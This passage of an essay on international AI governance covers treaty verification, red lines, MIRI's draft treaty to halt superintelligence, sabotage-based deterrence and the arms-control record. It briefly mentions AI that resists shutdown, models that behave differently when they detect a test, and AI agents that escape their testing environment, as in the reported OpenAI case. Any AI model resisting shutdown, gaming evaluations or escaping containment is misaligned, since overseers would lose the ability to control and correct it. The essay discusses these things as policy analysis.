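Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe the limits of the comparison with weapons. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, not just whether a banned substance is present. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI also changes every 6 to 24 months, so the agency would have to keep rewriting its procedures.

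Under past treaties, countries have avoided demanding special inspections when the country suspected of cheating had a powerful ally. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. No country would then have to accuse another, but the United States or China could still refuse to let inspectors in.

### Agreed red lines

Governments could instead agree on a short list of things nobody may do. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signatories include Robinson and Üzümcü, began in September 2025 and asked governments to agree on one by the end of 2026. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* reports that the call proposes a clear list of prohibitions, verification that auditors can check, and an independent body to oversee the system. The call's examples include letting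 AI launch nuclear weapons and building AI that people can't shut down, but it leaves the list to governments.

A short list of red lines is easier to agree on than a limit on the whole industry, and governments can add to it later. Some red lines are easier to verify than others. Evaluators could test whether a model resists shutdown, although it might behave differently if it detected the test. No country would let foreign inspectors examine its nuclear command system to confirm that AI has no control over it.

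In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for agreed red lines. New Vision's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026) reports that he described AI that escapes its testing environment as "too powerful", so such an escape could be one such line. OpenAI's agents had already escaped theirs in July. A red line is of little use unless governments also agree what happens when someone crosses it. For an escape like OpenAI's, they would need to decide whether the company must delete the model, stop using it until an inspection, or merely report the escape.

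Maria Ressa, a Nobel peace laureate, calls cooperation "the only rational way to pursue national interests" in the press release for the Global Call for AI Red Lines. In the two-country race with the original figures, that is true only if each country can check on the other.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Members could keep using today's safer AI systems.

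The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and requires monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. To enforce this, countries would track AI chips and put any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were leading chips in 2023, in a monitored facility. If each chip performs 500 trillion useful operations a second, an unmonitored cluster of 16 would take about four years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

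Like California's limit, this one would weaken as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, then after three years the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in less than eight weeks. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. The research ban is much harder to enforce, because a few people can do theoretical work without using much electricity. The draft relies on legal bans and various checks, including protection for whistleblowers.

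Scher and colleagues think the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They acknowledge that countries don't yet have the political will to adopt it. Since they wrote the draft, AI has become much better at AI research, so a secret project would need fewer people and the treaty would have less time to take effect.

A halt would also mean losing benefits. At the earlier figure of $10,000 per person for each year's delay, a ten-year halt would cost $100,000 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, the halt would have to cut the chance of extinction by at least one percentage point to be worthwhile, or by about nine points if the delayed AI would have prevented nearly every death. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.4% should oppose the treaty on either calculation, while someone who puts it at 20% might support it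 on both.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call this mutual assured AI malfunction. If one country seemed close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Each country would expect this and so hold back from seeking such dominance.

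Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this threat already exists, because data centres are large, visible and hard to defend. They want governments to make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection. In the two-country race, a credible threat of sabotage reduces the value of racing alone, much as a treaty with inspectors does.

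Critics, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, doubt that such a standoff would be stable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a government might not notice that a rival's research had advanced too far to stop, or might see danger where there was none. Suppose each of two countries has a 1% chance a month of mistaking ordinary research for a bid for dominance and attacking. Over five years, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 70%. An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war it was meant to prevent.

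A country could also hide its project, spread it across many sites or copy the model's weights abroad before an attack. The threat of attack would do little to prevent a catastrophe caused by ordinary commercial competition, in which no developer appeared to be seeking dominance. Deterrence might discourage a rush to build superintelligence, but it is a poor substitute for inspection.

### What past arms control suggests

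Countries have cheated on arms agreements. The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons in the 1970s while secretly running an enormous programme to make them. The treaty had no inspectors, and it still has no independent body to verify compliance by its 189 members (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

The ban on chemical weapons has inspectors and a better record. By 2023 its members had destroyed every chemical weapon they had declared. Even so, such weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993, according to *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026). Erath also notes that chemical weapons are generally thought to have little military use, which must have made them easier to give up. Governments see advanced AI as extremely useful, so persuading them to limit it will be harder.

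Arms control also depends on continued support from powerful countries. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The 1987 missile treaty collapsed in 2019, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026.

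This record is strong evidence that rivals can make agreements, since the Soviet Union and the United States accepted inspectors while they had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other. It gives less reason to expect an agreement to last. Countries might also gain more by cheating on an AI agreement, because hiding one successful superintelligence project might give a country a permanent advantage, while hiding a few extra warheads gained it little against a rival with thousands. That resembles the case in which inspectors would have to catch at least 72% of cheats.

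Strong enforcement could itself concentrate power. An agency that could shut down any data centre would give great power to whichever government controlled it, and a halt might preserve the advantage of the countries already ahead. But power is already concentrated without a treaty. Türk told the UN Human Rights Council that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. Requiring several governments to consent before the agency could act would make it harder for any one of them to misuse it.

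Statements from the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, conflict. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and keep their advantage in computing power. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, a largely Chinese group, complain that export controls reflect a zero-sum mindset and make countries less willing to cooperate. They want the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, and China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The two governments agreed in September on talks and an incident channel, but their agreement doesn't limit AI development.

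The United States could offer to ease its chip export controls for Chinese data centres that accept monitoring. This would give China a reason to admit inspectors and give the United States information it now lacks. But China would keep the chips if it later broke the agreement, so American negotiators would probably want proof that the monitoring worked before they allowed large exports. The two countries could first test it on one data centre in each country.
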